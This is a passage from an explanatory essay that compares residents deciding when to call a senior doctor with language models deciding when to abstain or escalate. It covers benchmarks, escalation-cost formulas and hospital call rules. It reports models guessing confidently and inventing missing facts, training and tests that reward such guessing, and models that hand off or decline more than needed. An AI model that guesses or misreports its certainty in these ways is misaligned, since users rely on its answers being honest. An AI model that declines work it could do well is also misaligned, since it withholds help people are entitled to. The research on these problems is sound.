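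This is closer to a resident's night than any quiz, but it can't show how often surgeons fail to notice that they should slow down. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement. Such surgeons are probably better than most at slowing down, and may remember the times it worked. In a companion article, *‘Slowing Down When You Should’* (2010), Moulton and colleagues describe the idea that slowing down is important for expert judgement as a hypothesis. In a follow-up project, Moulton Lab showed edited videos of gallbladder operations to ten surgeons who had each performed more than 250 of them, and asked them to think aloud. Everyone saw the same operations, so researchers could use this method to compare experts with residents and count the warning signs that each group missed.

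People can miss such signs because they cannot directly check how good their knowledge is. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that people estimate it from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. The cue usually works, and the correct diagnosis often does come to a doctor quickly. But a wrong diagnosis can come just as quickly, and then the doctor doesn't suspect a problem. This happens to the resident whose patient has a clot in the lung, because pneumonia is familiar and explains most of what they see.

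### Signals of doubt in a language model

A language model can also make general claims about its ability. If a user asks how reliable it is on drug doses, it may write that it is usually accurate but that a pharmacist should check. It would write much the same whether the next dose it gives is right or wrong. To judge a particular answer, researchers need a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

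The simplest method is to have the model state how sure it is after each answer. Researchers can also ask the same question ten times, such as when an event happened. If the model gives the same date nine times, it has probably learned the date, whereas five different dates suggest that it is guessing. A third method is to look for signs of error inside the model, for example in the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

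*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found models' stated confidence to be of limited use. A model that writes "90% sure" after everything has the same problem as the doctor who is 90% sure of every diagnosis. But the paper also cites research in which, with the right prompt, models' estimates became better calibrated as the models got larger. Such estimates also appear in tests of when a model should hand over a decision.

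Agreement between a model's repeated answers can also mislead, because a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it. Fraundorf and colleagues describe a similar problem in people. When the most common answer to a very hard question is wrong, more confident people are less likely to be right.

### How often models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis publishes current figures on guessing. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, and calls this the hallucination rate.

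In fall 2026, the rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, both at a high effort setting, which lets a model reason for longer before answering. In separate announcements, the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. It doesn't measure how often the model lacks the right answer, or what share of all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, but only 20 of the 80 answers it gave, or 25%, are wrong.

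The rate therefore needs to be read together with the number of correct answers. In an earlier version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably can answer few of the questions and declines nearly all of them. The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with their rates, these scores imply that out of 100 questions Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, while Opus got about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus gave more correct answers, but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

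Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 understates the progress.

Even a low rate doesn't prove that a model declines the right questions. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how the models would have done if forced to answer, as Eva and Regehr's participants were. If Gemini 4 Argon would have got most of its declined questions right, it is overcautious and has little sense of which facts it lacks. It is very good at noticing its own ignorance if nearly all of those answers would have been wrong. A high rate is also ambiguous, because a model may have some internal signal of doubt but guess anyway because its training rewarded guessing. Researchers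 could resolve much of this by asking the model the declined questions again and requiring an answer.

### Reasoning and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers often train such models by rewarding correct final answers in subjects like mathematics, where software can check the result. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, in the models they tested, the extra working made a model worse at noticing that a question has no answer.

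Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, combines 20 sets of questions and includes more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model counts as abstaining if it says that it doesn't know, asks for the weight or points out the problem. The researchers also made new questions by taking ordinary maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

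They tested 20 models and compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, even in mathematics and science, and often invented the missing facts. Raising their reasoning limit from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) generally made their answers to answerable questions more accurate, but it did not make them better at abstaining and sometimes made them worse. In another family of models, with a copy released after each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

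Because the researchers compared each reasoning model with the model it was trained from, the drop probably comes from the reasoning training. But two pairs of models are a small sample, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also used a small language model to judge whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time.

The reasoning models may have noticed the problem. Their working often expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't indicate this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an instruction describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. They doubt that this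 fixes a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But a model that declines the right questions when instructed must already have been able to tell at least some of them apart from the others.

Failing to abstain is not always a mistake, either. The models scored close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with information missing. But *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized model can get roughly 60–70% of these cases right from the incomplete description alone. A doctor might reasonably start from such a best guess, provided they said it was a guess and went on to look for the missing facts.

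Newer models can reason at length without guessing often. Both Gemini 4 models had low guessing rates at a high effort setting. But Artificial Analysis tests facts that a model may not have learned, while many AbstentionBench questions leave out information that no model could have learned. The 2026 rates also were not compared with those of a matching model without the reasoning training, so they cannot show what that training did.

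### Knowing what is missing

A person may notice that something is missing without knowing what it is. Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems, to test these two abilities separately. Each problem contains some known facts, rules that connect the facts, and a target for the model to work out. The researchers hide some facts and use *k* for the smallest number of them that would always settle the target. In an arithmetic example from the project's website, the target equals 3*C* − *F* − 25, where *C* and *F* are unknown. The model needs both values to work out the target, so *k* is 2.

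The researchers first gave models logic problems and asked how many facts were missing, from none to four, with "not sure" as another option. The models answered "none" on only 0.6% of the problems, but they gave the right number less than half the time when two or more facts were missing. When two were missing, their answers were too low about four times as often as too high.

The models did even worse when they had to name the missing facts. No model found the exact set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. They solved the problems correctly once the researchers supplied the missing facts, so the difficulty was not in the logic.

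The 0.6% figure probably overstates how readily models notice a gap in ordinary work. Asking a model how many facts are missing suggests that some are, and a model that assumed every problem was incomplete would have made no mistakes of this kind. The users in AbstentionBench give no such hint, which may be one reason models looked so much worse there. The models also differ, since Huang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, though stronger models had come out by late 2026.

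Huang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before their first question in the logic problems. Models that mentioned more of the needed facts were more likely to recover from a poor first question and to end up with enough information. General remarks that the problem was incomplete made almost no difference.

A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. The researchers compared conversations in which the first question asked for a needed fact with those in which only the second did. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. A more common problem was that models stopped asking too soon.

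In the medical problems, which follow diagnostic pathways from guidelines and textbooks, models reached the right conclusion less often when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually collected every fact they needed. In one example, a 35-year-old has arm pain. The model asks where it is worst and learns that it is the hand, then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and finally whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends. The answers point to trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the second question would have been different.

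A resident can often get help without knowing what is missing. "She's getting worse and I don't know why" is a useful call, because the attending can ask about the oxygen level, suspect a clot and suggest a scan. An agent's user may lack the expertise to do the same, so agents depend more than residents on identifying the gap themselves. If an agent reports only that something about the motor racing database seems unclear, the user has to find the problem. If it asks what the cut-off is for a quick pit stop, the user can answer in seconds.

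### How similar the experiments are

Tests that let people or models decline a question are the closest match between the two bodies of research. Eva and Regehr's participants and the models tested by Artificial Analysis all faced factual questions that they could leave unanswered. Only the people then had to guess at the questions they had declined, so the results can be used to compare how often each group declines but not how well each chooses what to decline. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* uses another method, in which students rate how certain they are of each answer. The top rating means that they would act without checking with a colleague or a reference. The researchers then test whether students are right more often when they are more certain. A model could take the same test with the same scale.

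A surgeon slowing down is only superficially like a model reasoning for longer. Surgeons slow down because they notice something in the operation. In AbstentionBench, the researchers set the limit on reasoning themselves, so longer reasoning was not a response to trouble. A fairer comparison would let a model decide how long to reason and check whether it spends longer on the questions it gets wrong, as the exam candidates did. To match the operating room, researchers would need to give an agent a long task that starts normally and goes wrong partway through.

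Even the medical problems in MT-InfoSeek only loosely resemble the task of finding missing information on a ward. A language model supplied the patient's answers, the test treated every question as equally burdensome, and Huang and colleagues say that it does not establish clinical readiness. The closest clinical study in the review by Davis and colleagues involved 17 British family doctors with extra training in children's palliative care. When asked what they needed to learn, they named biomedical topics but missed eight of the eleven most important needs that emerged from their diaries, in areas such as ethics and communication. They too had trouble saying what was missing, but from their training rather than from a particular patient's case. Residents would have to work through the same diagnostic pathways as the models before anyone could say whether they find missing facts more reliably.

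## Deciding whether to call

A resident who notices that a case does not fit still has to decide whether the doubt justifies a phone call. Some doubt is normal in medicine, and residents can't call about all of it. How much doubt justifies a call depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how disruptive the call would be. Residents also worry that calling will hurt their reputation, which can make them wait too long.

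### When a call is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the decision as a comparison of two costs. An agent has worked out what to do and has some chance *p* of being right. If it calls, a person has to spend time and effort, which costs *C*. If it acts and is wrong, the mistake costs a larger amount, *W*. Acting correctly costs nothing, so acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. The agent should therefore call when

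*C* < (1 − *p*) × *W*,

which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − *C*/*W*.

An agent or a resident should call for help when their estimated chance of being right is below the escalation threshold. If a mistake is four times as bad as a call, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is 70% sure should call, because acting alone would be, on average, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as bad as calling. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a call, the threshold is 95%, and even an agent that is 90% sure should call.

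The confidence needed to act without calling for help depends on the problem. A resident who is 90% sure how to treat a slightly low potassium level in a stable patient can reasonably go ahead, but the same resident should call when only 90% sure why a patient's blood pressure keeps falling.

The formula works only if the agent estimates *p* accurately. Suppose an agent always overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points. With a threshold of 95%, it will call only when its real chance is below 85%. At a real chance of 86%, it estimates 96% and acts alone, with an expected harm equal to 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 calls. The same bias does less damage when mistakes are less serious. With a threshold of 75%, the worst cases are those just above 65%, where the expected harm of acting alone equals about 1.4 calls, compared with one call for asking for help.

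An underconfident agent calls for help when it doesn't need to. If it underestimates itself by ten points and its threshold for acting alone is 95%, it will never act alone, because it will be only 90% confident even when it is certain to be right. Developers could correct underconfidence or overconfidence by moving the threshold by the same amount in the same direction as the bias, but only if the bias were the same on every task.

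### Where language models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models would pass a decision to a person if they weren't told the costs. The models made predictions about real decisions taken from records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender had approved a loan or which of two films a viewer had rated higher. Each model then received its own prediction back and either acted on it or passed the decision to a person.

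The researchers included statistical hints to control how much confidence was justified. One hint was that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. They varied the reliability of the hints to estimate what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half its decisions.

The table lists these thresholds. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how bad a mistake would have to be, compared with a call, for the threshold to be right.

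| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, in calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the model would probably hand off more than half its decisions even with a perfectly reliable hint. No cost ratio justifies that, because the formula always gives a threshold below 100%. Each of the other thresholds could be right for some job. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts alone far more readily, and it could not have predicted this from the model's size or family.

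These figures are approximate because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results, although several models' willingness to call rose and fell unevenly as the hints became more reliable. The models are also mostly small, and much stronger ones had come out by late 2026. Still, a 38-point gap between two models from one company is too wide for the rough fit alone to explain.

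The researchers then removed the hints to find out how the models rated their own accuracy. If a model passed on 30% of its decisions both without a hint and with one that was 85% reliable, they inferred that it rated its own accuracy at 85%. They compared this rating with the model's real accuracy for 304 combinations of model and case type. The model was overconfident in 201 (66%).

GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average: it estimated its accuracy at 80%, and the actual figure was 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some judgements about toxic comments. No single correction to its threshold would fix both errors. A model's confidence also didn't predict how often it called for help. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still called for help on most of its decisions.

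This method measures confidence indirectly. A model might call more often without a hint because the question seems incomplete, not because it doubts its prediction, and the method would count this as low confidence. A better check would be to also ask each model how confident it is and see whether the two measures agree.

Six of the models were also given moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They passed on between 68% and 100% of these decisions, and the hints made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju see this as a sign that the models recognised how uncertain the answers were. But even a model that was sure of its answer could pass on the decision because a person should make it, and the formula has no term for who has the right to decide.

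### Telling a model what mistakes cost

A developer who knows how much worse a wrong answer is than a call for help can tell the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a call, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. They then counted how often each model made the better choice between acting and calling, with and without extended reasoning.

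| Model and setting | Costs not stated | Costs stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extended reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, extended reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

For the Qwen model, reasoning and being told the costs each helped little alone, but together they raised the share of good decisions by almost 17 percentage points. Reasoning without the costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it call for help less, so it acted alone too often. GPT-5-mini benefited from being told the costs even at its lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because that setting still allows some reasoning.

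A likely explanation is that the instruction gives the model a ratio, not a threshold, so the model has to do a short calculation to turn "four times" into a decision about a hint that is 70% reliable. It is unclear how general the pattern is, because the researchers tested only two models and used fewer cases in the runs with extended reasoning. Results were much better when they trained the Qwen model to do the calculation every time.

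### What residents weigh

Residents have to judge for themselves how bad a mistake would be, how much a call would disturb the attending and what the attending would think of them, because nobody gives them a number for how much worse a mistake is than a call.

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving Professional Credibility*, studied this judgement among 124 members of hospital teams in a Canadian city, including 57 residents and 28 medical students. The work appears to share its 216 hours of observation with the team's study of trust. The researchers found three groups of influences:

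- the clinical question, meaning how important it was and whether it fell within the trainee's role
- the supervisor's availability and approachability
- the trainee's own skill, desire for independence and concern about being evaluated

Several of these fit the formula. The importance of the question affects how much harm a mistake would do, the trainee's skill affects the chance of being right, and calling takes more effort when the supervisor is hard to reach. But the formula leaves out trainees' concern about being evaluated. Trainees thought frequent or inappropriate requests threatened their credibility. To protect it, they built a case for why a request mattered, made a plan before asking, saved requests for a good moment and chose carefully which team member to ask.

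Some of these tactics are good for patients. Making a plan takes only a few minutes and can turn a vague worry into a useful question. Saving a question for the morning ward round does no harm if it concerns next week's discharge, but it could be disastrous if the patient is getting worse.

Stewart (2006), in *Asking for senior intervention*, interviewed doctors in the north of England in their first year after medical school. The doctors weighed how calling a senior would likely affect the patient, themselves and the team. The seniors on call often had to operate the next day, so the new doctors avoided waking them. One described ways to avoid calling at night about a drip line, such as switching the patient to tablets or delaying the treatment until morning. The same doctor once avoided ringing a senior known for getting annoyed, and thought the case through alone.

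Stewart listed the good and bad consequences that the doctors mentioned. None of the doctors described a way that not calling could help the patient they were treating, or that calling could harm that patient. The benefits they saw in not calling all went to the doctor, who could feel and look capable, or to the team, which could get on with its work. They also recognised that a call could take a senior away from other patients or leave the senior tired the next day.

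The doctors knew that seniors compared them. One had heard seniors discuss who called a lot and who wasted their time. Stories about angry seniors also circulated, though most doctors who told them had heard them secondhand. A senior who shouts at one new doctor can therefore discourage others from calling.

Some doctors followed personal rules instead of judging each case separately. One always asked for help after having to think about something twice, and another never did anything for the first time without supervision. Stewart found that everyone would call about some cases and nobody would call about others, so personality mattered mainly in the cases in between. Wiese and colleagues' review similarly reports that an intolerant supervisor may discourage requests only when the need for help is not clear-cut.

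Stewart, whose thesis was also published as *To call or not to call* (2008), was dissatisfied with the decision trees common in medical writing and compared the judgement to an ornate mobile, in which moving one part shifts all the others. At night, for example, a call is more disruptive, but fewer people are nearby to correct a mistake. This is a good objection to the formula as a description of how doctors think, but the formula is still useful for judging whether a decision was sensible, provided someone can roughly estimate the harms.

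The pressure to manage alone comes partly from residents themselves. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (Kennedy et al., 2009) traces it to trainees' desire to see themselves as real doctors, whom they pictured as independent high achievers, and to heavy workloads and constant evaluation. The paper suggests that supervisors involve trainees in the supervisors' own requests for help. A resident who sees an attending phone a colleague for advice may stop thinking that only beginners make such calls.

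Residents interviewed more recently in the Netherlands described the same pressure. In *An act of performance* (Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues, 2021), some residents said they never asked for help, so the interviewer began by asking about "checking" or "consulting" instead. The 18 residents put safe care first but also considered how a question might affect their assessments. Senior residents worried about getting a reputation for indecision. But asking questions could also help a resident be accepted as a member of the team.

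Galema, Wietasch and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 junior doctors for *Exploring Junior Residents' Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping*. Many were still hoping for a place in specialist training and feared they could lose their chance by asking the wrong person for help. Some waited as long as they could, combined several problems into one request, or went to a nurse or senior resident instead. One doctor called the supervisor about a critically ill patient and said the patient was "very bad", but never asked the supervisor to come.

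Galema and colleagues argue that power should count as part of the cost of asking for help, because the person a resident would ask often also controls the resident's career. In earlier research on organisations, Borgatti and Cross found that cost did not predict whom people went to for advice. Both may be right, since most employees can ask a colleague who has no say in their promotion. But Galema and colleagues relied on residents' own accounts of their choices, so their study cannot show how often fear of harming their careers stops residents from calling.

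Calling for help can also be awkward for practical reasons. In *Knocking for help*, Esack (2025), a trainee family doctor in England, describes having to leave a patient mid-appointment and interrupt a colleague who is seeing someone else.

### The private cost of calling

A small addition to the formula shows why these worries can matter. The addition and its numbers are an illustration, not a result from any of the studies. Suppose a call also costs the resident an amount *S* in lost credibility or a worse evaluation. A resident who takes this into account will call only when

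*p* < 1 − (*C* + *S*)/*W*.

Suppose a mistake is 20 times as bad as a call, so that the resident should call when less than 95% confident. If the resident dreads calling enough to make *S* four times as bad as the call itself, that threshold falls to 1 − 5/20, or 75%.

Suppose the resident is treating a patient for pneumonia and grows steadily less sure of the diagnosis. The chance that it is right is 97% at 11 p.m., 92% at midnight, 86% at 1 a.m., 79% at 2 a.m. and 72% at 3 a.m. The resident should call at midnight but calls at 3 a.m. At 2 a.m., the expected harm from carrying on alone is already 0.21 × 20 = 4.2 times the true burden of a call, but the resident still waits because a call seems five times as burdensome as it is.

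The same numbers show why residents save up their questions. Suppose a resident is 85% sure of the answer to a question. Acting alone has an expected loss of 3, which justifies a call, but to the resident the loss from calling seems to be 5. Acting alone on three such questions has an expected loss of 9. One call about all three takes three times as much of the attending's time but risks the resident's credibility only once, so the loss from calling seems to be 3 + 4 = 7. The resident then calls, although the first question was enough to justify a call.

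Dread of calling matters less as mistakes become more serious. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a call, the same dread lowers the threshold only from 99% to 95%. This fits the finding that personality and unpleasant supervisors matter mainly in borderline cases. It fits less well with the survey by Loo and colleagues, in which far fewer residents than attendings thought an unexpected collapsed lung required a call. Fear for their credibility should have mattered little in such a serious case. The residents may instead have been confident they could manage, or may not have realised that the attending wanted to know.

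Residents can also suffer personally for not calling. Stewart's doctors mentioned guilt, complaints and lawsuits, and one always consulted a senior when a patient seemed likely to complain, even if there was no medical need. If a resident expects to suffer for mistakes as well as for calls, the two fears can cancel out. In the example, a mistake would have to be as bad for the resident personally as another 80 calls to bring the threshold back to 95%. A resident who fears blame more than that will call too often.

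A late call could also come from overconfidence. A resident who overestimates their chance of being right by 20 percentage points will call at the same time as the one who dreads the attending's reaction, so the attending can't tell them apart by the time of the call alone. But if someone asks them at 2 a.m. how sure they are, the overconfident resident will say 99%, while the frightened one will say 79% and admit to not wanting to bother anyone. The overconfident resident needs feedback on past diagnoses, and the frightened one needs a supervisor who is easier to call.

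Supervisors can reduce the personal risk of calling by telling residents in advance when they want a call, which Wiese and colleagues found encourages residents to seek support. Some risk remains if supervisors hold some requests against residents. According to the same review, trainees who actively ask for help may get closer supervision and fewer opportunities, so the fear of calling has some basis. A rule requiring a call protects residents better, because nobody can take the call as a sign of weakness.

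### What training and tests reward

An agent has no reputation to protect, but the way developers train and test it can have a similar effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that most evaluations of agents focus on speed, accuracy and cost savings, and much less on whether the agent should have acted at all. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a request for help. A model that is only 5% sure of its answer scores higher on average by guessing than by asking for help. In terms of the formula, the test penalizes a wrong answer exactly as much as a call, so the threshold is zero.

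A test can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a request for help earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three, a model scores best by answering only when it is at least 75% sure. Raising that threshold to 95% would require a penalty of 19 points. The net score that Artificial Analysis publishes takes off as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That is much better than rewarding every guess, but a 50% threshold is still far too low for a job in which mistakes have serious consequences.

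Even a test that gives the agent someone to ask can discourage questions. A lucky guess earns the same credit as a checked answer and takes less time, so training that rewards faster success could unintentionally make a model less likely to ask.

The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues saw after training on verifiable answers is some evidence for this explanation. But half of the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested had thresholds above 90%, so training does not make every model reluctant to call. Those models also had an easier choice than most agents do, because the researchers asked them directly whether to act or call. An agent during a coding task has to interrupt its own work to ask. To test the explanation properly, developers would need to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalise wrong guesses in only one, and compare how often each asks for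 help.

The comparison with residents also has a limit. For a resident, the personal downside of calling depends on which attending is on call that night and can disappear when a kinder one takes over, but any reluctance a model acquires in training stays with it, whoever is supervising.

### Calling now or working a little longer

Besides calling or acting alone, a resident at midnight can often order a blood test, wait 20 minutes and then decide. An agent can similarly read one more file before deciding whether to ask.

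Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies this choice for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer. The analysis first compares handing over now with finishing alone. Unlike the earlier formula, it allows for the helper being wrong. If the helper is right with probability *q*, and finishing the work alone would cost a further *K*, the small model should hand over when

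*p* < *q* − (*C* − *K*)/*W*.

This is the same as the earlier formula when the helper is always right and no work remains. A less reliable helper lowers the threshold. If a mistake is as bad as 20 calls and no work remains, the threshold is 95% with a helper who is always right and 85% with one who is right 90% of the time. One of Stewart's doctors reasoned similarly, saying they would be slower to call a senior who dithered over decisions. A lot of remaining work raises the threshold, because handing it over saves that effort.

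This rule still leaves out the value of waiting for more information. Suppose a resident is 90% sure, a mistake is as bad as 20 calls, and the attending is always right. Acting alone has an expected loss of 2 calls and calling has a loss of 1, so under the rule the resident should call. But a quick blood test, which is as bad as 0.1 calls, will leave the resident either 99% sure or 81% sure, with equal chances. At 99% the resident can act alone with an expected loss of 0.2, and at 81% the resident calls, with a loss of 1. The average is 0.6, or 0.7 with the test included, so waiting for the test is better than calling immediately.

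The resident's confidence is still 90% on average after the test, but the test is useful because it separates the cases that need a call from those that do not. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which can be valuable even if nobody can predict whether the share price will rise or fall.

Waiting stops being worthwhile if the delay does enough harm. In this example, the harm from the delay and the burden of the test can add up to at most 0.4 calls. The total will usually be below that limit for a stable patient with an odd result, but may not be for one whose blood pressure is falling. The extra time also has to bring information that could change the decision. A resident who spends an hour rereading the same chart gains nothing from waiting, though it may feel more comfortable than calling.

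Shaikh ran a simulation in which the small model would get 60% of tasks right and the larger one 90%. Under the rule that ignores the value of waiting, the small model handed over 62% of the tasks after the first step and 68% in total, and 93.4% of the answers were right. Under a rule that accounts for it, the small model handed over only 40%, 96.0% of the answers were right, and the cost was lower. For most of each answer, the second rule called for handing over only if the estimated chance of success fell below about 8%, but this threshold rose to 75% at the last step because no more evidence was to come. Shaikh warns against reading much into scores above 90%, because the simulated larger model did equally well on easy and hard tasks.

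Both rules depend on a good estimate of the chance of success. Shaikh proves that when the threshold is set where handing over and finishing have equal expected loss, bad estimates add a loss of at most *W* times their average error. If a mistake is as bad as 20 calls and the estimates are off by five percentage points on average, the added loss is at most one call per task. Keeping this loss small requires estimates with both good calibration and good resolution.

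Confident errors do the most damage. Shaikh ran another simulation in which 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail looked like successes. Accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed help just as often. No threshold can fix this, because these tasks show no sign of trouble. Similarly, the resident who mistakes a clot for an ordinary pneumonia sees no reason to call.

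Shaikh then tried the idea on two real coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 257 short programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. As the smaller model wrote, software estimated the model's chance of success from the probabilities the model assigned to each next piece of text. If the estimate fell below 50%, the software stopped the model and passed the task on.

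At the start of an answer, the estimates were almost useless for telling future successes from failures. By the end, a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 76% of the time. Waiting therefore improved the evidence, though many failures still looked like successes. The system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and solved 74.7%. A system that always let the small model finish first needed 43% more text in total to reach about 75%.

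The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, but neither model solved the other 43. A fixed *q* leaves out that the problems that make a junior call are often hard for the senior too.

The savings are probably smaller than they look. Shaikh counted text from both models as equally costly, although the larger model has almost five times as many parameters and costs more to run. Shaikh also used the same threshold throughout, so the rule that accounts for the value of waiting was not tested. The test covered only one pair of models, both tiny by the standards of late 2026.

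The small model also never decided to ask for help. Separate software watched it and made that decision, more like a heart monitor sounding an alarm than a resident picking up the phone. The software has no reputation to protect and was not trained with rewards for finishing tasks, but it can respond only to signs it measures. An agent that needs a person also has to consider that the person may be asleep. If an answer could take until morning, the agent may do better to send its question early and continue with work that does not depend on the reply.

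## Rules that require a call or a stop

The calls discussed so far depend on the caller noticing a problem and judging that it justifies a call. A rule can replace much of this with a simpler check. If a hospital requires a call whenever a patient goes to intensive care, the resident only has to know that the patient is going. A developer can likewise make an agent stop before it deletes anything, even if the agent is sure that nobody needs the files.

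### Lists of events that require a call

Researchers at four Harvard teaching hospitals asked surgical residents about critical events, such as a cardiac arrest, an unplanned breathing tube or a transfer to intensive care, to measure how often they kept their attendings informed. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) reports that residents had not told the attending about 26 of 80 events, or 33%. Residents said everyone they contacted was receptive, so unfriendly attendings don't seem to be the main reason, though residents may have avoided the less approachable ones. For 61 of the 80 events, residents thought the patient would have been safe without a call.

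The hospitals then agreed on a list of events that required a call at any hour. According to MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, it included:

- admission, discharge, and transfer into or out of intensive care
- cardiac arrest, an unplanned breathing tube, a new heart rhythm problem or unstable circulation
- a significant neurological change, a major wound complication or an unplanned transfusion
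- an invasive procedure or operation
- a treatment error that required action
- a trainee's concern, or a request from a nurse or another doctor to call the attending

Each specialty could add its own definitions, because a urologist and a neurosurgeon worry about different things.

After the hospitals adopted the policy, gave residents a pocket card and sent periodic reminders, residents failed to tell the attending about only 1 of 47 critical events, or 2% (Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues, 2011, *A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns in Inpatient Surgical Care*). With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, but that is still far below the earlier 33%. The share of weekend patients who had gone more than 24 hours without a visit from an attending also fell, from 61% to 33%.

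The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes during those years may explain part of the improvement. In the first round, the researchers learned about events by asking residents. If they did the same in the second, some residents may have been reluctant to admit to a missed call that now broke a rule. But that reluctance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 26 missed calls to one.

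It is less clear that the rule worked because it was compulsory. AHRQ PSNet's *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns* (2017), a summary by a US government health agency, mentions an editorial that stressed the value of simply making expectations explicit. Loo and colleagues had found in their survey that residents and attendings disagreed widely about when a call was necessary, and a pocket card could reduce that disagreement even if nobody enforced the rule.

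The case for the list also depends on whether the extra calls helped patients. In the first round, attendings changed the patient's treatment after 18 of the 54 events that residents told them about. If each change corrected a mistake, calls like these are worth making when a mistake is more than three times as bad as a call. But residents had thought a call was necessary for 19 of the 80 events, and all 18 changes could have come from those. They probably didn't, but these totals do not prove that attendings improved any case in which the resident saw no need to call. Researchers could find out by counting how often the treatment changed after calls that residents thought unnecessary.

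A military hospital in the United States adopted a similar list after a serious incident. *Nighthawk* (Sadowski, Medina and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve events that residents had to discuss with the attending within an hour. Some had already happened, such as a death or a cardiac arrest. Others were steps the resident was about to take, such as performing an invasive procedure, discharging a patient at night or ordering a scan with contrast dye. An attending who hears about a step beforehand can still stop it. Residents drew up their own plan before calling, so they still got some practice in making decisions.

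Of the 34 residents who had worked under the new system and answered a survey, 27 wanted to keep or expand it, while a minority complained of "too much supervision". The hospital had also added a senior resident to the night team, so the survey does not show what residents thought of the list alone. Sadowski and colleagues collected no data on patient outcomes or on how often residents had called before the change.

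### Calls planned in advance

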